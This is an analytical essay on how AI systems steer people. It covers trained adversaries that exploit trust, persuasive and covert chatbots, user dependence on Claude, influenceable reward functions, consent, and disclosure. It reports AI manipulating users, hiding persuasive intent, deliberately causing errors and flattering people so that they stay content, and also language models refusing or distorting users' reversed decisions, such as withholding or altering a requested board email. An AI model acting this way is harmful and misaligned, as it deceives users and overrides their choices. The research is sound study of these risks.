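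The adversary learned several tactics on its own. It gave many rewards on the target side at first, then fewer once the person had settled there. It used up the other side's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that side. People who chose the other side and won nothing tended to switch back on the next trial, so the adversary put a reward on the other side for that trial.

This worked only because the imitation was good. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard mathematical model of learning, and when they ran it against their imitation of people, the bias was only 58 per cent. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same weakness in simulations, where a schedule reached 70 per cent if its designers had assumed the right kind of learner but only 52 per cent if they had assumed the wrong kind. Such steering therefore depends on data about how people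 behave in the specific situation, which a company that runs a popular app has in large amounts.

The second task tested attention. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about how the current participant was doing. People made 11.7 errors on average, a small increase over the average of 9.5 when the order was random.

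In the third task, each participant played an investor who received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send some of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible as the partner repaid generously early on, cut its repayments once the investor trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that chose repayments at random.

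Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a partner to equalise the two players' total earnings. It encouraged people to invest and then shared the proceeds, which left a smaller gap between the players than random repayments did. This partner and the exploitative one differed only in their objective. Both steered the investor by building trust in the early rounds, so an observer who saw just those rounds might struggle to tell them apart.

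### Why nudges look so weak

The winning entry in the competition had an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 1.16, meaning that the average difference was 1.16 times the typical spread between individuals. Ordinary nudges have much smaller effects. In the largest recent review, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so averages of published results are usually too high.

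Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a correction for this bias, and the average effect fell to 0.04. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

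Even so, some nudges may work well. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information, but the evidence on nudges that change the structure of a choice was inconclusive. Szaszi and colleagues stress that effects vary enormously, and they are less pessimistic about defaults, the options people get if they do nothing.

Government trials avoid much of the problem of publication bias. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", covering 126 trials and 23 million people. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, those nudges had a small effect, raising take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals.

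Several differences could explain why a simple game produced a shift of 20 points. The game's participants had no earlier preference for either side, while someone choosing lunch usually has tastes and habits. The algorithm also determined everything participants learned about their options, and it had a hundred chances to influence them. A typical nudge, such as a reminder letter or fruit at eye level, is a small part of what a person knows about the decision, and it doesn't change when they ignore it. The low average effects of such nudges are therefore weak evidence about a hypernudge, which keeps adjusting when people don't respond to it.

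*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) argues that weak nudges can still be ethically objectionable. A nudge that helps fewer people has proportionally smaller benefits, but some objections to it are just as strong. For example, if it is wrong for a government to influence citizens in ways they cannot inspect, it remains wrong when few of them respond. Weak influence can therefore be illegitimate even though it is unlikely to amount to control.

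### Chatbots that argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group.

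In experiments, a conversation with a chatbot was between 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. This may be because a chatbot can answer the particular doubts a person raises, as a hypernudge responds to refusal, but a conversation also has room for more arguments. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect remained.

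Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply asking it to be persuasive. Psychological methods such as moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. Models were generally more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

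In another method, similar to the trained adversaries, a separate model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points on average for freely available models and made a small one about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model.

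All of these people had agreed to discuss an assigned topic for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, some received a version that covertly argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

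An eight-week covert campaign by a chatbot moved users' opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used the normal chatbot over the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month.

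The covert chatbot's main limitation was that it had few opportunities to steer users. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end of the experiment. Even if the whole effect came from those 60 per cent, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them.

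Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into a political argument. That seems right for a single policy that few people discuss, but it is less reassuring about matters that come up in every conversation, such as how much a user relies on the chatbot. A shopping assistant can also try to influence people whenever they ask what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a sponsored product 40.7 per cent of the time when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, and more often when it promoted products openly.

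People may be easier to steer when they depend on a machine for information they can't check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which 108 people worked with an AI for half an hour on realistic tasks involving 40,000-word documents. When the AI was trying to cause mistakes, error rates rose by 40 percentage points. Few people could have read the documents in that time, so they had little means of checking what the AI told them.

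### What personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models are more persuasive when they tailor their arguments to the individual. They gave the models each person's initial opinion and reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no version added more than 1 point.

Other results look far larger. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent. A rise in odds can sound bigger than it is, since this one would take a 50 per cent chance of persuasion to 64 per cent. The study compared a chatbot that had personal data with human debaters who had none, so the figure includes any advantage the chatbot would have had without the data.

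Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on personalisation as mixed, with some studies finding gains of about 3 percentage points and others finding little or nothing. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results may conflict because researchers personalise in different ways. Knowing someone's age and party may add little to what they reveal in conversation, while knowing their personality or moral values might help more. None of these studies tested an assistant that had read a person's messages for years. So far, chatbots have become much more persuasive when given more facts to use in their arguments than when given information about the listener.

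### Reasonable choices, selected evidence

Suppose someone in the reward game has won 8 times in 22 tries on one side and never in 8 tries on the other. Every result they saw was genuine, so they have good grounds for preferring the first side. The algorithm steered them by controlling which results they saw, and it would have had little power over someone who ignored the results and chose at random.

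These experiments are a problem for the view that something controls a person only when it bypasses their reason. The exploitative investment partner relied on the investor's reasonable belief that someone who has repaid generously will do so again. The most effective chatbots made factual claims, and a listener who changes their mind in response to claims that seem relevant is reasoning, even if some of the claims are false.

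A defender of that view can reply that selecting someone's evidence interferes with their reason without bypassing it completely. Renzo defines manipulation as interference with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, which fits the hidden rewards well but fits the bar on the screen less easily. The bar was accurate, and participants could explore the whole range of positions. Even if the machine had disclosed that *m* was always 5/11 of *h*, the best position would still have been 0. To do better, participants would have had to change the rule, perhaps by misleading the machine while it was learning.

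The machine's power in that experiment came from setting the consequences of each choice. An employer who designs a bonus scheme has the same kind of power, and employees can know the whole formula and respond to it rationally. Whether they are under the employer's control therefore depends on who wrote the formula and whether they can reject it, as well as on how they reason.

### From a group to a person

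An algorithm can have a strong average effect but weak control over any one person. In the reward competition, the reported effect size implies that how often participants chose the target side varied with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If that variation followed a bell curve, roughly one person in eight chose the target side less than half the time, even with the best algorithm in the contest.

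The same calculation for chatbots gives even less certainty about individuals. The open conversation about basic income shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person who had that conversation and one who did not, the first would lean further towards the chatbot's side about 60 per cent of the time. For the eight-week covert campaign, the figure is 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

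Small shifts can still matter across a population. A change of one percentage point could decide a close referendum, so a company might swing the result without reliably controlling any single voter. That would be a serious political wrong, but a different one from controlling a person.

Simple tasks also leave out most of what makes people hard to control. The participants had little at stake, no friends to consult and almost nothing else to do. A program that can usually get a person to click on the left can produce very few of that person's normal states, so it is far from controlling them in Dennett's sense.

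A better test would give the same person several targets in random order and count how many the system could reach. It could also vary the person's incentive to resist. In the reward game, for example, experimenters could offer a participant one cent, then ten cents, then a dollar for each choice against the target. If the share of target choices fell sharply as the payment rose, the algorithm would have influence but little control. The case for calling it control would be much stronger if the share barely changed, even among people who knew about the payment.

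## Lasting changes in what users want and can do

The steering experiments all had a fixed reference point, such as the side of the screen an algorithm favoured or what a voter thought of basic income beforehand. There may be no reference point as firm for a system that someone uses for years, because the system has helped shape the person who must judge whether it did them good.

Joan, a hypothetical 41-year-old accountant, talks to a chatbot about her work most evenings. At first she wants security and a promotion. Eight months later she resigns, trains as a gardener and says she has never been happier. The chatbot may have helped her notice what she had always cared about, or its training may have led it to praise her talk of quitting because such praise brings users back more often. Joan might describe the change just as happily in either case.

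### Loops that feed themselves

Positive feedback between a recommender and its user can change opinions as well as tastes. Suppose a reader's political opinions determine which articles they open. The software supplies more articles like those, and the reader's opinions shift a little to match. The reader then starts to click on articles with slightly stronger opinions, and the software treats those clicks as new evidence of their tastes. The reader may also mistake this selection for a fair sample of what people think.

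Evidence for the "filter bubble", the best-known version of this worry, is mixed. In 2015 a research team working with Facebook reported that the company's feed algorithm only slightly reduced the opposing political content people saw, and that their choice of friends reduced it more. Facebook had an interest in that result, but it suggests that software shouldn't be blamed for everything people see and do online.

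Compulsive use can grow through a similar loop if each visit is rewarding. Some designs also make the reward unpredictable, as gambling machines do. Pulling down a phone screen to refresh it sometimes reveals a new message and sometimes nothing. The neuroscientist David Redish calls this kind of weakness a "failure mode". For example, opioid receptors evolved to help us recognise things of value, but heroin stimulates them directly.

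It is still unclear how often heavy app use resembles addiction in this sense. The groups Time Well Spent and Moment collected figures in 2017 showing that people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and that 64 per cent regretted their use of it. Those who felt regret weren't necessarily addicted, but they still had a standard by which they were wasting their time. Joan is harder to assess because her standard may have changed along with her behaviour.

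Skills can also decline through a feedback loop. Suppose Joan writes difficult emails at a level of 7 out of 10 and a chatbot writes them at 8. She lets the chatbot take over, and after a year without practice she has dropped to 5. Delegating has widened the gap from 1 point to 3, which gives her a stronger reason to keep delegating.

Losing a skill may not matter much. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS as disempowered. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values. Joan could probably get worse at writing emails without much harm. But if she stopped weighing big decisions herself, she would also get worse at spotting bad advice, including the chatbot's.

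### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for such effects in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to rate the conversations, group similar ones and summarize the groups.

The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the study mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. Anthropic's summary gives the example of a person who is thinking of quitting a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for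 other roles, or get them to put pay and titles above the creative work they care about. They might also send, unedited, a cover letter drafted by Claude that leaves out what really motivates them.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | How often severe cases occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
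| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. These rates are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing.

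The users mostly asked for what they got, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to say next, and they seldom pushed back. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some got word-for-word romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic stresses that people gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude obliged. This describes each exchange fairly, but earlier answers can also encourage a habit of asking.

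Severe dependence on Claude appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. Roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved someone whose support from other people had collapsed. The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not establish whether Claude had created the dependence or whether people who were already struggling had turned to it. For the same reason, they could not measure whether anyone's skills had declined.

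Randomised trials are better suited to establishing cause. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological and social well-being. In one, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed an AI's personal advice.

Sharma and colleagues also examined how users rated disempowering conversations, using a second sample made up of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a value judgment or taken an action against their own values, but above average when a user seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

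Part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, as when someone said "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. A person who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to resent the chatbot that confirmed it.

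The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the rise, which may reflect changes in who leaves ratings. They also tested a reward model of the kind developers use to train chatbots. On 360 artificial prompts, picking the replies it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering. Training on its scores would therefore do little to protect someone like Joan.

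### Four ways to judge a new career

The study's definition depends on which values are authentically Joan's, which no one can determine from a transcript. One could compare her new career with what she wanted before the conversations, what she would have wanted if the chatbot had done nothing, what she would conclude after good reflection, or what she approves of now.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model that makes these choices explicit. Ordinary learning software maximises a sum of rewards, *R(s, a, s′)*, for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s′*. The model adds a variable, *θ*, for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward, now written *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, can be high for an event under one *θ* and low for the same event under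 another, and the software's actions can change *θ*. The designers therefore have to choose which *θ* to use when adding up the rewards.

Suppose that different versions of Joan would give these scores:

| Who judges | A year of accountancy | A year of gardening |
|---|---|---|
| Joan before the conversations | 6 | 3 |
| Joan if the chatbot had done nothing | 4 | 3 |
| Joan after good reflection | ? | ? |
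| Joan now | 2 | 8 |

If we judge by what Joan wanted earlier, she should have stayed in accountancy. This baseline prevents the chatbot from changing her and then citing her gratitude as justification, but it also means that what she wanted in January always overrides anything she learns later. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that serves a client's initial preferences, and so encourages unhealthy patterns of thought if the client endorses them at the start.

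Serving a person's earlier wants can even leave them hating the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. Software that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, though he then rates every period of his life as a poet at −10.

It may be unclear which earlier version of a user to serve. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) describes an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for help with his will. The billionaire knows he is growing senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he misremembers what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he remembers being.

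The second baseline allows for changes that would have happened anyway. In the table, a merger at Joan's firm would have soured her on accountancy without any help from a chatbot. Carroll and colleagues use this baseline to define influence. Write *π* for the system's way of choosing actions and *π₀* for doing nothing. The system influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

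Without the system, the person's state of mind would probably have taken a different course. Comparing the two courses is a good way to measure how much the system changed the person, but it is a poor guide to whether the system should have done so. For example, without the system, Joan would have stayed in a job she liked less and less.

The comparison also counts plain information as influence. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) makes this objection to Max Harms's stopgap, which would penalise an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. If the chatbot correctly told Joan that a local college waives its gardening course fees for people over 40, that alone might change what she wanted. No one can observe what Joan would have wanted or done without the conversations,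 either. A trial that withheld the chatbot from a random group could estimate how many accountants would have quit anyway, but not whether Joan would have been one of them.

Judging the change by what Joan would conclude after good reflection looks fairest, since she could approve of gardening and still condemn the way she came to it. But the question marks in the table may have no answer. She might reach one conclusion if she spent a week in a garden in May and then studied her pension, and another if she did them in the reverse order. Byrnes wonders whether people given unlimited time to reflect would stay sane, and how many of them would end up with true beliefs. Someone also has to estimate what Joan would conclude, and a chatbot that was confident of its estimate could use it to overrule what she says, much as Frazier does with the residents of *Walden Two*.

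Joan's present approval is based on experience, because she has now tried both careers. But present approval is also the easiest baseline for a system to exploit. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries about health satisfies them more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content, and the assistant scores well.

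Later regret can also mislead. If Joan hurts her back, she may regret a decision that was sound when she made it. But when a system gains from pleasing people, regret is better evidence than approval, because the system has an incentive to produce approval whether or not it is deserved.

One might try to avoid choosing a single judge by scoring each year according to what Joan wants that year. Over ten years, accountancy would earn 6 × 10 = 60. Gardening would earn 3 + 9 × 8 = 75 if Joan scores the first year by her January preferences and the other nine by her new ones. The chatbot therefore scores higher by changing her. It would score just as high if her new life were recruiting for a cult and she had come to love that as much as gardening. Carroll and colleagues found that they could fit both flattering and sinister stories to the same mathematics, and concluded that the mathematics alone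 may not identify the right standard.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal allows the system to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as satisfied with the result as if it had done nothing. Joan, as she was in January, would object to gardening, so the chatbot could not lead her to it. In several of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition. They compared eight objectives, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be of much use. They remain guardedly hopeful, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

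### Is counsel different from manipulation?

Byrnes suspects that the search for a baseline fails for a deeper reason. On this account, the difference between good counsel and manipulation comes from a false picture of the will:

1. We can't predict other people in detail, and we experience this as a fact about them. Each person seems to have a will that starts things and has no causes of its own.
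2. We decide who is responsible for an action by tracing it back to such a will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press to Bob.
3. In reality every will has causes. Hormones make people want food, and upbringing and last night's conversation affect what else they want. The trail has no natural end.
4. The better an AI can model a person, the more of these causes it will find, and the less sense it will make of leaving a choice "up to" that person.

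Byrnes adds that the words for changing other people's desires partly express approval. People who become good at it tend to call it inspiration or leadership, and Dale Carnegie's famous manual is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. The practical fear is that an advanced AI with a goal, even one that sincerely wants to avoid manipulation, might gradually shift people's norms towards that goal while classing every step as helpful advice. Byrnes's "current guess" is that no definition of manipulation is exact enough to prevent this.

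The third step is surely right, but it doesn't rule out a principled line, because some differences between causes matter. One commenter on the essay describes deception without mentioning free will, as one party spreading falsehoods and another believing them and acting in a way that serves the first. Dennett's contrast between a gunner and a drone pilot likewise describes control without mentioning free will. There is also an answer, which depends on causes, to whether the chatbot would have dropped the subject of quitting if Joan had found a good reason to stay.

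Byrnes replies to such suggestions that a well-defined concept can overlap with the intuitive one without replacing it. This reply is strongest in the hardest version of Joan's case, where the chatbot tells her nothing false and isn't aiming for a fixed conclusion, but over eight months its choice of topics changes what she counts as a good reason. Requiring the chatbot not to care what she ends up believing would not help much, since a good teacher does care. We lack a way to say which changes in a person's standards are good.

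### Trusting the process in advance

Abram Demski, replying to Byrnes, thinks this is too pessimistic and offers a test of the process of change. Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* builds it on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which says that people should trust their own future opinions. For any claim *X*,

P_now(X | P_later(X) = p) = p

If Joan learns that she will later be 90 per cent sure that gardening suits her, she should be 90 per cent sure of it now. So her present confidence should equal the average of the levels she might reach, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up 90 per cent sure or 20 per cent sure, she should now be 55 per cent sure.

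Now suppose Joan knows that the chatbot will make her 90 per cent confident whatever gardening is like. Its conversations then give her no information about gardening, so she has no reason to defer to the opinion she will hold after them. We can therefore use the principle to identify a persuader who chose the conclusion beforehand, without appealing to an uncaused will.

People rightly refuse to trust some of their future opinions. In a year they will remember less about what they had for lunch yesterday, and drink or exhaustion can make their judgment worse. Many people refuse heroin although they expect they would enjoy it and want more. Demski calls a process of changing one's mind "legitimate" if it deserves trust, which he distinguishes from whether someone endorses it. An AI built to maximise endorsement would probably find processes that people endorse by mistake.

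In January, Joan might have said that she would trust a change of mind that came from talking to gardeners, working a trial week and studying the pay, but not one that came from late-night flattery. Judging the change by which processes she would have accepted beforehand improves on all four baselines. She can accept a process without knowing where it will lead, so this test doesn't freeze her old preferences, and her later happiness doesn't justify a process she would have rejected.

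But the test leaves a lot to judgment. Demski lists dozens of features that can make reasoning more trustworthy, from valid logic to giving other people a chance to object, and expects no simple theory to cover them. A commenter points out that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to different outcomes. Byrnes accepts "legitimate" as a helpful word for a "complex soup" of desires, but not as an exact definition.

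Gradual change is a more serious difficulty. In the discussion below Armstrong's essay, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about a similar idea. Christiano wanted an AI to follow its user's current values and to affect those values only in ways the user wants. Dai worried that small errors could compound, because once the user's values had changed, nothing would bring the AI back to the original ones.

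The same could happen to Joan. Suppose each month's change has a 95 per cent chance of being one she would have been right to trust the month before. If the changes are independent, the chance that this is true of all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. In January, Joan therefore needs to consider all eight months together, not just whether she approves of February's change.

### Drawing the line case by case

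Another commenter replying to Byrnes concedes that there is no sharp line but argues that people can draw an adequate one anyway. Users would tell the AI to avoid whatever they consider manipulation and to report anything doubtful. In the commenter's example, an AI fond of pink ponies admits that it keeps presenting possible futures in ways that emphasise them, and the user can then allow or forbid this. Christiano had proposed something similar in 2018, suggesting that users ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation and object if it is trying to change their beliefs. Armstrong replied that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers.

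The lack of a definition is not a strong objection to this view. Courts decide whether someone put undue pressure on a person making a will, and most people can tell a decent career adviser from a cult recruiter. Mistakes will happen, since some people who consent to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated by their coach or therapist. But institutions can tolerate some mistakes, and they learn from them.

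A better objection is that an AI that can influence its user may also influence what the user regards as manipulation, or steer them away from asking about it. This concern is not purely hypothetical, since in the ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected, users approved of conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs. Joan's own verdict on her eight months with the chatbot is therefore weak evidence. Her sister, who has never used the chatbot, would be a better judge, and so would reviewers who read the conversations without knowing how things turned out.

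That solution needs people whom the system has not influenced. Byrnes fears that an advanced AI could shift the norms of a whole culture, and if nearly everyone took advice from the same few systems, independent judges would be hard to find. Byrnes's warning holds for an AI of that kind, because nobody has a definition of manipulation that such an AI could safely apply to itself. The warning gives much less reason to doubt judgments about Joan's chatbot today.

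Under Demski's test, those judges should ask whether Joan in January would have been right to trust these eight months of conversation to change her mind. Even if she becomes an excellent gardener, the answer is no if the chatbot chose its replies because they kept her talking.

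## Consent, disclosure and the power to refuse

Joan accepted the chatbot's terms of service when she opened her account. If she later complains that the chatbot changed her, the company can reply that she agreed to use it and was free to stop. The strength of that reply depends on what she agreed to, what she knew about the advice she was getting, and how easily she could have changed or refused it.

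### What a user agrees to

Asking for consent once, at the start, suits a device whose behaviour stays the same, but not one that learns new ways to influence its user. Suppose a driver accepts "personalised safety alerts" in May, and by September the car has learned that a photograph of the driver's children works better than a chime. Neither the driver nor the manufacturer could have known this in May. The phrase in the contract may cover the photograph legally, but nobody asked the driver whether the car could use their children to frighten them.

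Users change too. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) criticises chatbot rules that classify people as vulnerable or not at registration and then treat the answer as permanent. An illness, a separation or redundancy can make someone vulnerable within a couple of months. The paper is about who needs protection, but consent can go out of date in the same way. Joan signed up as an accountant who wanted a promotion, and within months she was discussing whether to resign.

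Consent to a stated goal works better for a system that learns. Patients agree to an operation without approving every cut, and the surgeon can adapt as long as the aim stays the same. Timmer, Kool and van Est argue in *Ethical Challenges in Emerging Applications of Persuasive Technology* (2015) that the user and the provider should agree on the goal of persuasion. But a driver who wants help staying awake has already agreed to the goal that the photograph serves, so the agreement has to limit the methods as well. A driver might allow sounds, vibrations and the steering trace, but rule out anything about the family.

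Consent that the user can withdraw at each step protects people most, but it takes a lot of their attention. Cora's implant could not sensibly ask her permission several times a day. Step-by-step consent can also defeat the purpose when someone wants a system to hold them to a plan. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an AI assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. An assistant that treated every new request as cancelling the old rule would have been less useful. The programmer needed a separate way to cancel the rule.

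A reasonable compromise is to ask users for consent again when the system changes in kind, for example when it starts to use a new type of data, pursue a new target or try a new type of method. Small adjustments, such as sounding the chime a little earlier, would not need fresh consent. But software can find a new method by trial and error without anyone at the company noticing. To know when to ask, the company would have to restrict the software to approved methods or regularly examine what it had learned, which costs money.

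### Labels and reasons

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The evidence so far suggests that this knowledge does little to weaken persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this effect.

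Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested on-screen labels during conversations. In late July, 1,500 British adults talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Only the label differed between participants.

| Notice | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
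| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed even though nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. They probably learned nothing new from it, since 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The third notice quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to hide its goal. People who read it argued back more and thought worse of the campaign's methods, though they were no angrier.

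This is good evidence that a chatbot's purpose matters more to people than its nature. What would happen outside an experiment is less clear. Participants had to exchange at least two messages, whereas a real voter could close the window after reading the notice. People may also stop paying attention to such notices after seeing hundreds of them, and a campaign could lie about the instructions it gave its chatbot unless someone can check them. A smaller shift isn't always better, because a wary person may dismiss accurate claims along with misleading ones.

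Ordinary nudges may keep more of their effect when disclosed than the chatbot did, judging by the experiments that Stuart Mills cites. Some people who know about an influence and still respond to it have accepted it, like a customer who learns why the fruit is at the front, takes an apple and thinks no more about it. But Zaire knew exactly why she was seeing advertisements for baby products, and they still made her doubt her plans. If disclosure leaves an effect unchanged, people may approve of the influence, may have known about it already, or may be unable to resist it. The way to find out is to give them a means of turning it off and see whether they use it.

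### A partner with settings

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, studied what people do when they can change a machine's behaviour. They had 116 people play a cooking game with an AI partner, in which the two cooks put onions in a pot, dish up the soup and deliver it. Participants earned a bonus for every dish. The AI could come in three forms:

- With the controllable partner, the participant chose before each round whether to encourage or discourage it from handling onions and from delivering dishes.
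- With the fixed partner, the participant could see these settings but not change them.
- With the hidden partner, the participant had no information about the settings.

On each of two kitchen layouts, participants played three rounds with each partner and then picked one for a final round. After adjusting for scores, McDonald and Gonzalez estimated that participants would choose the controllable partner more than half the time in every layout. Participants also rated the controllable partner as more effective and more enjoyable than the hidden one, by about 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, even when the two delivered the same number of dishes.

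The fixed partner is the most useful of the three for judging disclosure because participants could see its settings but not change them. Seeing the settings made it seem almost as predictable as the controllable partner, but participants did not find it significantly more effective or enjoyable than the partner whose settings were hidden. They liked the machine better only when they could also change its settings.

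In three of the five layouts, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think people were willing to give up some performance for predictability. People may also have been inexperienced, since three rounds are too few to find the best of nine combinations.

People's preference for control over a system does not prove that they have it. The experiment did not test sham settings, which might have pleased participants just as much. Participants did give lower ratings when the partner seemed to ignore its settings, and the drop was larger when they had chosen the settings themselves. But in the kitchen they could see who was carrying the onions, so they could check whether the partner was following its settings. It is much harder for a viewer who tells a video site to show less of something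 to check whether the site has done so.

### Changing course with a language model

Users control a chatbot mostly by telling it what to do. In October 2026, Yang reported on whether this still works when an instruction contradicts everything the user said before.

In the first test, software played an executive who spent ten rounds discussing the removal of a senior employee, Alex, with a language model. The executive then reversed course and asked for an email or announcement reflecting the new decision, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. GPT-5.5 fulfilled all 45 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fulfilled four. Claude seldom refused outright, and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. The earlier conversation accounted for the unfulfilled requests, because when Yang sent five of the six models the same requests without it, they fulfilled all 130.

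Of the 197 messages the six models delivered, 71 contained changes the executive had not requested, mostly apologies or conciliatory wording. In a second, harder test, each model helped a founder think through taking a company public, until the founder decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included an email that reported this decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing a pause or a delay instead.

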